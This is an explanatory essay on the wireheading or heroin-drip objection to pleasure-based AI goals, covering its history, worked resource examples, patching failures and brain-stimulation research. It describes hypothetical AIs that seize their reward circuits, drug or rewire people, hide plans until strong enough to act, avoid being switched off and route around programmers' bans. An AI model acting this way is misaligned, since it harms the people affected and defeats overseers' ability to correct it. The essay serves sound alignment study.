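# The wireheading and heroin-drip objection to AI goals based on pleasant experience or on reinforcing processes

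## The objection and the terms it uses

The wireheading objection, or heroin-drip objection, is an argument against certain goals that people might give to a powerful AI system. The everyday version is that a system told to make people happy will put them all on heroin. The more careful version is that if the goal is pleasant experience, the most effective way to reach it may be to keep minds in artificially stimulated pleasure, with little else in their lives. That limiting case is the *drip outcome*. Heroin stands for whatever would produce the pleasure most effectively, though heroin itself may do so poorly. The argument would work equally well with an electrode, a drug nobody has invented or a redesigned brain.

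The objection can also be made against goals about how good states arise and persist. A heroin drip both pleases the person on it and brings them back for another dose, so a system told to promote whatever reinforces good states might also choose the drip. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued at length about the pleasure version of the objection. The version about processes seems to have no canonical statement, so anyone examining it has to reconstruct it from work on related subjects.

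### Targets, signals and pleasure

A *target* is what developers build or train an AI system to bring about. A *reward signal* is the number a learning system uses to strengthen whatever behaviour came before it. In an animal's brain, some pattern of activity plays that role. *Reinforcement* is the strengthening itself, which makes a behaviour or a state more likely to recur. Targets and reward signals are easy to confuse because developers usually pick a signal they hope will track the target. When an owner gives a dog biscuits to make it obedient, obedience is the target and the biscuits are the signal. If the dog learns to open the cupboard where the biscuits are kept, it can get them without obeying.

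An *experience-based target* is an amount of pleasant experience, whoever has it and whatever causes it, such as "as many hours of contentment as possible among the people of this town." An hour of contentment in the garden counts the same as an equally pleasant hour on a pill. A *process-based target* concerns how states come about or keep going, as well as which states occur. An example is "strengthen whatever it is in this town that makes contentment recur." Two towns whose people feel exactly the same today could score differently on this target if contentment sustains itself in one town but results from a chance spell of good weather in the other.

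*Pleasure* means the felt pleasantness of an experience, such as a warm bath or the relief of finishing a tax return. *Hedonism* is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a being, and only displeasure is bad in itself. A hedonist can value friendship or knowledge, but only for the pleasure they lead to. *Hedonistic utilitarianism* adds that the right act is the one that yields the greatest total of pleasure minus displeasure.

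Developers who think hedonism is false might still choose pleasant experience as an AI's target because it looks easier to measure than a good life. A convinced hedonist might refuse to give an AI that target for fear that the programmers would define pleasure incorrectly.

### Wireheading by an AI and wireheading of humans

*Wireheading* means acting directly on a reward system to produce the signal or feeling that normally accompanies a good result. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, illustrates it with a counter inside an agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is. If something turns the counter up, the agent becomes very satisfied without getting any closer to its goals.

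Writers on AI use "wireheading" for two different events. Sometimes they mean that an AI raises its own reward signal. For example, an AI that aims only at its own future reward could seize its reward circuit and hold the signal at maximum. John Danaher recounts this example, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard (2013) compares this kind of case with the experiment behind the word, in which a rat pushed a bar to send current to the reward centre of its own brain. Ring and Orseau (2011) described the software counterpart, a "delusion box" that lets a learning agent raise the reward it observes. They showed that reinforcement-learning agents, which act to collect reward, will choose to use the box. More recently, in *Does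 self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?*, Africa and Ting looked for the same incentive in language models whose grades for their own work feed into their reward signal.

AISafety.info points out that an AI that wireheads itself might do no harm if it then stops doing anything. It becomes dangerous if it acts to keep people from interrupting it. Some researchers doubt that AI systems would pursue their reward this way at all.

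Wireheading can also mean that an AI turns up people's reward signals instead of its own. A powerful AI with the goal "make humans happy" pumps people full of heroin, or makes them feel good in some other way that leaves out much of what makes life worth living. The heroin-drip objection is about this case. If the AI's target really was pleasant experience, it has met that target without cheating.

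AISafety.info classifies both events as outer misalignment, a mismatch between the goal developers specify and the one they had in mind. In the heroin case, this classification assumes the developers had something besides pleasure in mind. A note on the site acknowledges that some pure hedonists would say only pleasure and pain matter.

Many unwelcome ways of reaching a goal are not wireheading. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong looks for the boundary using the example of an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. Armstrong counts it as wireheading if the AI rewrites its reward counter, tampers with the wire that feeds the counter, threatens the people who decide what goes down the wire, sets every barometer in the world to a high reading, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Armstrong does not count filling the atmosphere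 with carbon dioxide, which would be a lethal failure of alignment, because the pressure really would go up.

He draws his definition from these cases. An AI wireheads when it takes control of a system that measures some property of the world people want to improve, instead of improving the property itself. The measuring system must also be much smaller than the property it measures, which is why small domes count as wireheading and a single dome around the whole planet would not. This condition makes borderline cases unavoidable, since the small domes could grow and merge until they covered the Earth.

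Wireheading in this sense is one kind of what Armstrong calls a Goodhart curse, in which someone pursues a stand-in for a goal and loses the goal. A school that teaches to the test is pursuing a stand-in, but it isn't wireheading, because teachers would drill pupils in skills and facts anyway. Armstrong is less sure about an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It drove in circles hitting the same targets, which kept raising its score, and never finished the race. He leans towards saying that this isn't wireheading either, because the game offers little to do besides hitting targets. The same trick would be closer to wireheading in a city-building game, where the score is supposed to reflect many things.

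The heroin drip is wireheading in the plain sense of direct action on the reward system, whatever anyone thinks of pleasure, and Armstrong treats the human case as clear. Whether it is also a failure depends on the role pleasure played in the target. If pleasure was a measure of something larger, such as a life that goes well, then stimulating the brain's pleasure centres changes the measurement without improving what it measures, like setting a barometer by hand. If pleasure itself was the goal, the measurement and the goal are the same thing. Armstrong writes that when the true goal is the measurement itself, there is no wireheading, just an AI with the correct objective, and he repeats the title of an earlier post, *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019). Using the word to condemn the drip outcome assumes that hedonism is false, which is one of the points in dispute, so the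 word cannot settle the argument with a hedonist.

### History of the example

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. In Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy*, first published in January 1969 as *The Organleggers*, a man is found dead in a locked apartment with a transformer plugged into his head. He has apparently starved while continuously stimulating his pleasure centre. Niven mentions the rat experiments of the 1950s in his stories as the source of the idea.

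As an argument about AI, the objection began with a proposal that now seems open to it. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) wanted something better than Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because laws are ambiguous and he did not want a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He suggested giving machines emotions instead. Developers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as innate values, "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy". Hibbard did foresee that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore warned against reducing its values to a single number and offered a mother's love for each of her children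 as the model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has written on the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that Hibbard's goal would be satisfied by "euphoride", his name for an imaginary drug, or by quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces. The drug leads to the heroin-drip outcome, in which people still exist and presumably feel wonderful. The mannequins raise a separate objection, because they have no experiences at all. They are a problem for a machine that mistakes the signs of happiness for happiness. That mistake comes from a fault in the definition of happiness, and it could arise even if pleasure were the perfect goal.

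Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered both at once. He argued that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions, and that it would build a model of the world in which human happiness goes with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and drug addiction goes with unhappiness. He compared such a mind to a baby, whose love for its mother starts with warmth and milk and grows into something much richer. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but he had never been tempted to give her drugs or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

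The reply works only if the machine's richer understanding of happiness also becomes its goal. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, pressed Hibbard on this in June 2006. By then Hibbard had refined the design so that the machine would recognise human emotions as accurately as any person does and would model what makes each human happy over the long term. Powell answered that it would find the pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that the aim was long-term life satisfaction, and that most people would not recognise it in someone whose pleasure centres were permanently on. Powell said the machine would then switch on the "satisfaction centers", or whatever they are, and leave those on instead. He added that he would never do such a thing because he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's AI aimed only at what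 makes them happy. Hibbard countered that what people say is part of how they express happiness, which is a fair point about people as they are now but helps less once the AI can change what they will say.

By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley-faces. In a draft chapter that year, Yudkowsky asked whether an AI built on Hibbard's plan would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the scenario contradictory because it needs an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley-face from a human face.

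Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that the AI can tell real smiles from molecular smiley-faces, and that the problem is which of them it counts. If its training data consist of smiles marked with a plus sign, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked with a minus sign, a rule that later accepts molecular smiley-faces fits the data exactly as well as one that rejects them. The data don't determine which rule the programmers intended. He then supposed that Hibbard somehow conveyed the concept without error, so that the AI counted only real human smiles. The AI would get its smiles by pleasing its programmers while it was weak, but once it was strong it would wire their faces into a permanent smile and start making copies.

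That last step is much more relevant to the heroin drip than the smiley-faces are, and Hibbard later accepted something very like it. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that an AI on his plan would modify humans so that it could satisfy them more easily. He still held that the smiley-face argument was wrong, though he now called it moot. Both views seem reasonable, because a capable enough system might well learn to recognise human satisfaction as people do, and it would still have a reason to modify humans.

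Bostrom (2014) brought the example to a much wider readership in *Superintelligence*. He first pointed out that no computer language has a built-in term for happiness, so a programmer must ultimately define it using mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers, not a philosopher's paraphrase. In the passage that circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, the AI's final goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". At first the AI gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and makes money, and the sponsor grows more pleased as it becomes more capable. Then it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. If it is not yet strong enough to get away with this, it may hide the plan until it is.

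Bostrom calls this kind of failure "perverse instantiation", in which the AI achieves its stated goal in a way its makers would have hated. Prohibiting one method may only lead the AI to another unwanted one. IEET's article recounts a series of examples that begins with an AI whose goal is to make people smile. It paralyses their facial muscles. When the programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When they change the goal to making people happy, it puts electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Bostrom grants that the AI may understand that nobody meant this. But its final goal is to make people happy, so knowing what the programmers meant is useful to it only as a means to that goal, for instance to keep them from switching it off too early.

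The examples in this history involve hypothetical machines, so they are evidence about what a goal permits rather than about what any AI system has done. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2014) calls the failure "corrupting the reward generator" and identifies it with Bostrom's "perverse instantiation". The name fits Hibbard's old design, in which human happiness was the source of the machine's reward, so an AI that drugged people would be wireheading them and raising its own reward signal at the same time. His remedy was to have the AI evaluate outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time, which is meant to remove the advantage of changing the people who judge the outcomes.

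## The argument against making pleasure an AI's goal

Written out in steps, the objection to an experience-based target looks like this:

1. The AI's target is the total amount of pleasant experience.
2. The AI brings about whichever reachable arrangement of the world contains the most of it.
3. That arrangement is the direct stimulation of minds kept for the purpose.
4. That outcome is bad, or far worse than other outcomes the AI could have brought about.
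5. So developers should not give an AI this target.

Premise 1 only describes a choice developers might make. Premise 2 is a claim about how the AI decides, premise 3 about brains and technology, and premise 4 about value, so someone can reject any one of these and keep the others. A hedonist may reject premise 4 because they think the world with the most pleasure is the best world, while an engineer is more likely to doubt premise 2.

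Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, make the argument with a story about a genie. The genie says it will return in fifty years to enforce, throughout the universe, whatever consistent moral principles its listener gives it. If the listener chooses hedonistic utilitarianism, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each in an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible. The genie is powerful enough to use efficient methods that nobody expected, and it follows its instructions exactly, without common sense. Muehlhauser and Helm think a sufficiently powerful AI would resemble it in both ways, though they add that nobody can predict exactly what such an AI would do.

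### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of resources to spend on producing pleasure. It can support ordinary lives, keep brains alive and stimulate them with electrodes, or keep brains alive on a drug.

| Arrangement | Cost of each | Pleasure from each | How many | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lives | 10 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Brains with electrodes | 2 | 100 | 500 | 50,000 |
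| Brains on a drug | 2 | 90 | 500 | 45,000 |

The electrodes produce ten times as much pleasure as ordinary lives, because the AI can keep five stimulated brains for the price of one ordinary life and each brain feels twice as much pleasure. If stimulation felt no better than ordinary life, at 50 per brain, the total would still be 25,000. At 10 per brain, a fifth of the pleasure of an ordinary life, the two arrangements would tie. Whether drugs or electrodes give real brains much pleasure is a question for neuroscience, but for an AI with this goal, they don't have to give more than an ordinary life does, as long as they are cheap.

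The target might instead count only the hundred people who would otherwise live the ordinary lives. Wiring up all of them takes 200 units and yields 10,000, twice what they would have had. The AI still chooses the electrodes, but it has nobody to use the other 800 units on, so it no longer matters that stimulation needs few resources. Premise 3 then holds only if stimulation feels better than ordinary life.

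There is some reason to think that a mind designed for pleasure could produce it more efficiently than ordinary human life does. Pleasure and pain evolved to steer animals towards survival and reproduction, and this limits how much pleasure animals get. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, suggests that orgasm may be less intense than the pain of a deadly injury because dying costs an animal far more reproductive success than one sexual encounter gains it. Someone designing a mind for pleasure alone could ignore these evolutionary limits and make the pleasure as intense as possible. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe biological minds as a small part of a much larger range of possible minds. It would be quite a coincidence if ordinary human life were the most efficient source of pleasure in that range.

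The word "reachable" in premise 2 also matters, because ordinary lives are the best arrangement the AI can reach until it can build electrodes or make the drug. Developers who test it early will therefore see the behaviour they hoped for, as the project's sponsor did in Bostrom's story. Bostrom calls the later change in behaviour a "treacherous turn", and it can happen without any plan to deceive.

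### Why patches fail one after another

Suppose the developers foresee this plan and forbid electrodes. The AI then switches to the last row of the table and keeps 500 brains on the drug, for a total of 45,000 units of pleasure. This reduces the total by a tenth, whereas going back to ordinary lives would reduce it by nine tenths. If the developers ban the drug as well, the AI switches to the next-best arrangement. Ordinary lives yield 5 units of pleasure per unit of resources, so they become the AI's best option only after the developers have excluded every arrangement that yields more, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

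When developers ban a behaviour, the AI's next-best option is likely to resemble it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably scored highly on the AI's goal, since the AI would not otherwise have attempted it. A close variant will tend to score highly for the same reasons.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the process with an AI whose goal is human happiness, which its programmers have defined in terms of states of human brains. The AI starts by telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. When it becomes clever enough to think of giving people heroin, the programmers attach a penalty of 100 points to doing so, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official list of prohibited drugs, and it plans to research a new one. They penalise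 forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it designs a separate machine to do so. Later it considers paying humans to do it, and then an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After the programmers penalise persuasion, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. Then it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce very high levels of natural opiates.

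The story assumes conditions that favor the programmers. They spot each plan before the AI carries it out, and until the last step the AI doesn't deceive them or stop them from changing its goal.

According to Arbital, this sequence should be expected only under three conditions. First, the AI has to be searching for whatever leads to its goal, so that blocking one route leaves the others open. Second, the options have to be too numerous and complicated for anyone to check them all. A programmer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can confirm that none of the other eight is also a centre square, but nobody can do this for every chemical that acts on the brain. Third, the programmers must lack a complete definition of what they want. They have one in chess, because the rules settle which final positions count as wins, but for happiness they have only words that seem simple.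 "Poisonous" seems simple too, although an exact description of which molecules are poisonous would be enormously complicated, and a description of "happy, but not in some worthless way" would probably be even more so.

In a loose parallel, businesses often respond to a ban on a profitable practice by switching to one that barely stays within the letter of the law. Arbital concedes that law-abiding humans are a poor analogy for algorithms, so the example mostly shows that the pattern can occur outside a thought experiment.

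A commenter under the entry agreed that patching would fail but doubted that it would come up much. The commenter thought no reasonable developer would build a system to maximise something while excluding a list of known bad solutions, because the approach looks doomed from the start. That may be right about developers, but the sequence of patches is still a good answer to anyone who defends the pleasure target by proposing to ban the heroin.

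### Hedonium

If engineers reduced what a stimulated brain needs from 2 units to 0.01 with no loss of pleasure, the same 1,000 units would yield 10 million units of pleasure. The limit of this process is *hedonium*, Shulman's word for computing matter optimised to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. Some writers call it "utilitronium". *Hedonium*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, notes that "utilitronium" can also cover whatever else a utilitarian might want to maximise, such as satisfied preferences.

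Shulman points out that the Sun's energy output is several orders of magnitude greater than the energy that goes into life on Earth. If a civilisation spread through the galaxy and devoted even a modest share of its resources to hedonium, a hedonistic utilitarian could ignore every human and animal life on Earth, because they would make no noticeable difference to total pleasure. This could happen without anyone disliking ordinary lives, because they would produce far less pleasure than hedonium from the same amount of matter.

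In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how an AI might get more pleasure out of the same hardware. It would leave out any mental faculty that isn't essential to pleasure, so it might simulate only reward circuitry and skip memory, sensory perception, language and executive function. It might simulate minds coarsely, without the lower-level workings of neurons. It might also look up the results of common computations in a table instead of performing them, or have many minds share most of the same machinery. The AI would take every shortcut that its definition of pleasure allows, so a small error in the definition could fill the galaxy with machinery that feels nothing, which would be a disaster by the hedonist's own standard.

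Hedonium is also further from human life than the heroin drip, because it need not contain anyone recognisable as a person. The philosopher David Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, thinks this is one reason almost no one finds the idea appealing. Someone whose matter became utilitronium would not expect the resulting bliss to be theirs, whereas a person whose usual level of happiness rose greatly would keep most of their memories and values. Pearce nonetheless suspects that converting the world into utilitronium is a "disguised implication" of classical utilitarianism once biotechnology is mature enough. Some people welcome the prospect, according to the definition of hedonium on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion has taken place. The post *Hedonium is AI alignment* argues for it. These supporters accept premises 1 to 3 and reject premise 4.

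### Bad measures of happiness and correct measures of pleasure

Some examples offered as versions of this argument show a different fault, in which developers want pleasure but measure something else. An AI that maximises smiles may produce smiles on people who feel nothing in particular, and an AI that maximises satisfaction ratings may fill in the forms itself. Neither AI produces much pleasure, so neither example counts against pleasure as a goal.

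Repairing the measure would fix only one of the two faults. An AI that could detect felt pleasure perfectly would have no reason to fake smiles or ratings, but it would have every reason to build the electrodes, because in the example they really do produce the most pleasure. People who object to that result are objecting to the target, which a better sensor would not change.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* called the galaxy of molecular smiley-faces one of the stupidest possible examples and asked why he had not made the same point with an AI that puts a drug in the water supply and makes everyone profoundly content. The drug illustrates a different point, because an AI with a perfect concept of happiness could still use it. In a later version of Hibbard's plan, people's expressions of agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky predicted that the AI would then mass-produce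 things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which is the same kind of failure as the smiley-faces.

How developers define pleasure can determine what goes wrong when an AI maximises it. Muehlhauser and Helm consider two definitions. Under the first, which comes from neuroscientists, pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. An AI that maximises this gloss in humans could apply it to everything they sense, or rewire them to feel it while lying motionless on the ground. If the neuroscience is right, those people are in bliss, and the objection is that pleasure was the wrong goal. The second definition counts anything that works as a reward signal, including a number in a digital mind. An AI with that definition could build trillions of tiny minds, each running its number as high as it will go. Unless a high number feels like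 something, the AI has produced no pleasure, and the developers have measured the wrong thing.

Muehlhauser and Helm also find that replacing pleasure with satisfied desires doesn't remove the problem. Any goal defined by people's mental states gives an AI a reason to alter those states. People's present desires often conflict with one another and with their neighbours' desires, so an AI could satisfy human desires most fully by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground.

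In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a well-known attack on the whole subject, Loosemore dismisses scenarios in which a supposedly friendly AI does terrible harm as logically incoherent, and predicts that a system built that way would immediately detect the fault in itself. This has some force if the developers wanted people to flourish and the AI can see that its plan conflicts with what they wanted. But if the AI's goal is total pleasure and it measures pleasure correctly, there is no conflict to detect. Hibbard's point that an intelligent mind would connect drug addiction with unhappiness has the same limit, because it gives the AI a good reason to avoid heroin and look for something that makes people happier.

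### Would a limited pursuit of pleasure avoid the result?

Premise 2 assumes that the AI will always seek as much pleasure as possible. People who value pleasure seldom do this. Most are satisfied after a good dinner, for example, and don't go looking for more. So developers might have the AI pursue pleasure only up to a sufficient level, or combine pleasure with other goals.

Pleasure and a good life usually go together, but they diverge in extreme arrangements that only a very wide and determined search would find. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, calls this pattern "extremal Goodhart". A slightly wrong goal may track the right one across familiar options and lose all connection with it at the extremes. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that moral theories agree about charity and theft, but that utilitarianism taken far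 enough would have us tile the universe with "rats on heroin". Carlsmith doesn't think the general argument is airtight. He suggests that values could "saturate", meaning that having more of a thing eventually stops mattering, and asks whether developers could make an AI's values saturate too, if that is what protects human values from this problem.

Suppose the target in the resource example is any total of at least 5,000. A hundred ordinary lives now meet it, and the AI gains nothing by going on to 50,000. This is an improvement, because the target alone no longer gives the AI a reason to prefer the electrodes. But fifty stimulated brains also yield 5,000, and they use 100 units of resources instead of 1,000, so an AI with even a slight preference for saving resources will choose the brains.

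Uncertainty makes this worse. A hundred ordinary lives reach exactly 5,000, so one bad harvest would leave the AI short. If it wants to be as sure as possible of reaching the level, it can wire up fifty brains and spend the remaining 900 units on 450 more as insurance, which brings back the original outcome. In Bostrom's example of the project's sponsor, the AI prefers electrodes because they achieve its goal "more fully and reliably". With a sufficient level, the AI no longer gains by achieving the goal more fully, but electrodes are still more reliable. The developers could set the level well below 5,000 to leave ordinary lives some margin, but then the AI might let those lives get worse. If they set it above 5,000, ordinary lives would fail to meet it and stimulation would be the only way left.

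A ceiling for each person has a different weakness. If no one's pleasure counts beyond 50, a stimulated brain is worth only as much as an ordinary life, but it needs a fifth of the resources, so the AI still prefers 500 stimulated brains to 100 ordinary lives. The developers would also have to fix the number of people. With 100 people and a ceiling of 50 each, ordinary life and stimulation score the same, so the target gives the AI no reason to prefer either.

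Adding other goals might make an AI favour ordinary lives, since they contain friendship, knowledge and other goods that electrode stimulation lacks. How well this works depends on how the developers combine the goals. Suppose they add everything up on one scale, and an ordinary life costs five times as much as a stimulated brain that yields 100 units of value. The ordinary life then has to be worth more than 500 to win. If its pleasure is worth 50, its other goods must be worth more than 450, or nine times the pleasure. If the cost of a stimulated brain falls by half, those goods must be worth more than 950, so adding the goals together only delays the heroin-drip outcome until stimulation becomes cheap enough.

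Letting each good count for less as the AI produces more of it would help, because the AI would then spread its resources across the different goods. But it could still put those goods into separate lives. It might use 100 units of resources to produce pleasure in fifty stimulated brains and the other 900 to support scholars who aren't enjoying themselves. The developers can prevent this by counting pleasure only when it occurs in a life that also has the other goods. They would then have to say what a good life contains, and they probably chose pleasure as the target to avoid doing that.

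Limits also have to be part of the goal or bind the AI for some other reason. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning has the form of hedonistic act utilitarianism, with reward in place of pleasure. Because the training objective is to maximise reward, Roff expects the system to seek more and more of it, and she suggests constraining its actions. Whether systems trained this way actually pursue reward is a separate dispute, but her discussion of rule utilitarianism applies directly to limits. If people follow a rule only because it usually leads to the most happiness, they have no reason to follow it when breaking it would lead to more. Similarly, an AI that stops at a sufficient level only because stopping usually serves total pleasure would drop the limit when exceeding it would produce more pleasure, which is when the developers need the limit.

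Premise 2 might also fail because powerful AI systems don't work like this. In the discussion under Arbital's entry, the two sides identified this as the point where they disagreed. One side expected advanced systems to choose actions by their consequences, or to maximise something over a rich set of options. The other was thinking of systems that act on human approval, and the first replied that those would probably end up maximising something too once the details were worked out. Neither side had evidence from systems that powerful, and the question is still open.

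*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* extends the doubt about maximisers by arguing that developers don't need to build AI systems whose long-term goals they would be happy to see pursued extremely hard. They can aim for systems that follow instructions safely, where small errors in motivation do less damage. If this works, it is a good way to avoid the heroin-drip outcome because, as step 5 recommends, developers would not give the AI a target like total pleasure.

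## What brain stimulation and heroin do to pleasure and desire

Premise 3 says that the arrangement with the most pleasure is the direct stimulation of minds kept for the purpose, so it depends on how good the stimulation feels. Rats that press a lever for electric current all day and people addicted to heroin can make the premise seem obvious. But these cases show how hard animals and people will work to get something, and that is separate from how good they feel once they have it.

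### Rats with electrodes

Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that rats would work to receive electric current in their own brains. They discovered this by accident while studying sleep, when one rat kept returning to the place in its cage where it had received stimulation. They then implanted electrodes in various parts of the brains of 15 male rats and put each rat in a box with a lever that switched on the current.

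SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for school students, lists the results by electrode site. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, towards the front of the brain. They spent 75 to 92 per cent of the time responding when the lever delivered current, and 6 to 21 per cent when the current was off. A rat with its electrode in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, rarely pressed the lever. Two rats with electrodes in a midbrain site responded only when the current was off, so they may have disliked it. Most sites had only one or two rats, so the comparison between sites is rough.

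*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) mapped these effects more fully. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats repeatedly stimulated themselves at 36 points, avoided stimulation at 11, and showed no change in motivation at the other 29. At the best sites, rats pressed the lever up to 7,000 times an hour, almost twice a second. Well-fed rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next lever, and they endured far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

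One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Others pressed steadily for an hour a day over several months. This persistence also depended on where the electrode was placed. A rat with an electrode in the forebrain pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or all 24. Olds took this as a sign that it had had enough. He saw nothing similar in rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain.

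In Niven's story the man with the transformer in his head starves, and people often say the rats did too. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied how the chance to press a lever for brain stimulation affected how food-deprived rats pressed for food. The feeding schedule matters a great deal in such a test, because a rat with food always in reach can press for stimulation and still eat at other times. But if it can get food only during a short daily session and spends that session on the stimulation lever, it will starve, even if it would gladly have eaten an hour later.

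Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, let one rat stimulate its own brain around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute, or about 42,000 a day, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. The rat must have kept drinking, since it could not have lived 20 days without water. A rat can apparently keep stimulating itself almost indefinitely and still stay alive, though one animal is weak evidence.

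Rats don't always choose the strongest current they can get, so turning up the current isn't a reliable way to make stimulation more rewarding. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers. Both levers delivered the same burst of current, but one also raised the strength of the current slightly and the other lowered it. Both rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range, one for four hours and the other for six. Perhaps a stronger current reached neighbouring tissue where stimulation is unpleasant, which Olds thought happened at some sites in the hypothalamus.

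### Human patients

Rats can't describe what they feel, so reports from the few people who have had such electrodes are important. Some of these reports come from work that nobody should repeat. The psychiatrist Robert Heath reported two cases in the early 1960s, and Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) recounts his notorious 1972 study of a patient known as B-19, a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy who had been repeatedly hospitalized for suicidal depression. Heath implanted the electrodes for other reasons, then decided to test whether pleasurable stimulation would encourage the man to have sex with a female prostitute.

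The experiment succeeded by its own standards and became infamous as an episode of gay conversion therapy. The man had consented, but a suicidal patient who depends on his doctor can't easily refuse, and this part of the study aimed to change his sexuality, which did nothing for his depression. The case is also weak evidence for premise 3, because one man's behavior under stimulation doesn't establish how pleasant the stimulation was compared with the rest of his life, or whether the pleasure would have lasted.

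*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) gives a much fuller account of a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She noticed that it also produced erotic sensations. According to the passage that Mind Hacks quotes, she got the most pleasure by running it continuously at 75 per cent of full strength, with short bursts at the maximum, although these bursts didn't bring her to orgasm. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. Sometimes she begged someone to limit her access to it, but soon demanded it back.

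Over the next two years she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself and became almost completely inactive. When Portenoy and colleagues tested her during stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and lost feeling, her verbal abilities declined and her cortisol, a stress hormone, rose. They concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

Her life came closer to the drip outcome than most lives have, and it doesn't sound like a happy one. But the stimulation did give her pleasure, so she isn't an example of craving without enjoyment. Other patients seem to have fared better. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who grew quite fond of the morphine-like sensation he got from switching his implant on and off.

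### Wanting and liking

The woman's behaviour is easier to understand if desire and pleasure are different processes in the brain. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues call them *wanting*, which drives an animal to seek something, and *liking*, which is the enjoyment of getting it. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an essay on LessWrong, summarises their experiments and related work.

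To separate pleasure from desire, researchers first needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal works, so they used facial expressions. Rats show more signs of liking a sweet taste when they are hungry than when they are full. They normally gape at very salty water, but lick their lips at it when their bodies are short of salt. People likewise report that intense salt tastes unpleasant unless they lack salt. So the expressions seem to track pleasure, at least for tastes.

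Researchers then changed the level of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal one another. When they lowered it or blocked its effects, wanting fell but liking didn't. People who took dopamine-blocking drugs still enjoyed amphetamine and cocaine but wanted them less. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine-producing cells, enjoyed chocolate milk as much as other people did. Raising dopamine increased wanting. Mice with extra dopamine worked harder for sweet food and were harder to distract, but showed no more enjoyment when they got it. In people, the rise in dopamine after a drug correlated with how much they said they wanted more of it, but not with how much they said they liked it.

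An animal can even want something it has never enjoyed. Berridge and colleagues deprived rats of salt for the first time in their lives and then gave them intensely salty water. At the first encounter, the rats' brains showed activity associated with wanting, before the rats could have learned that salt would now taste good.

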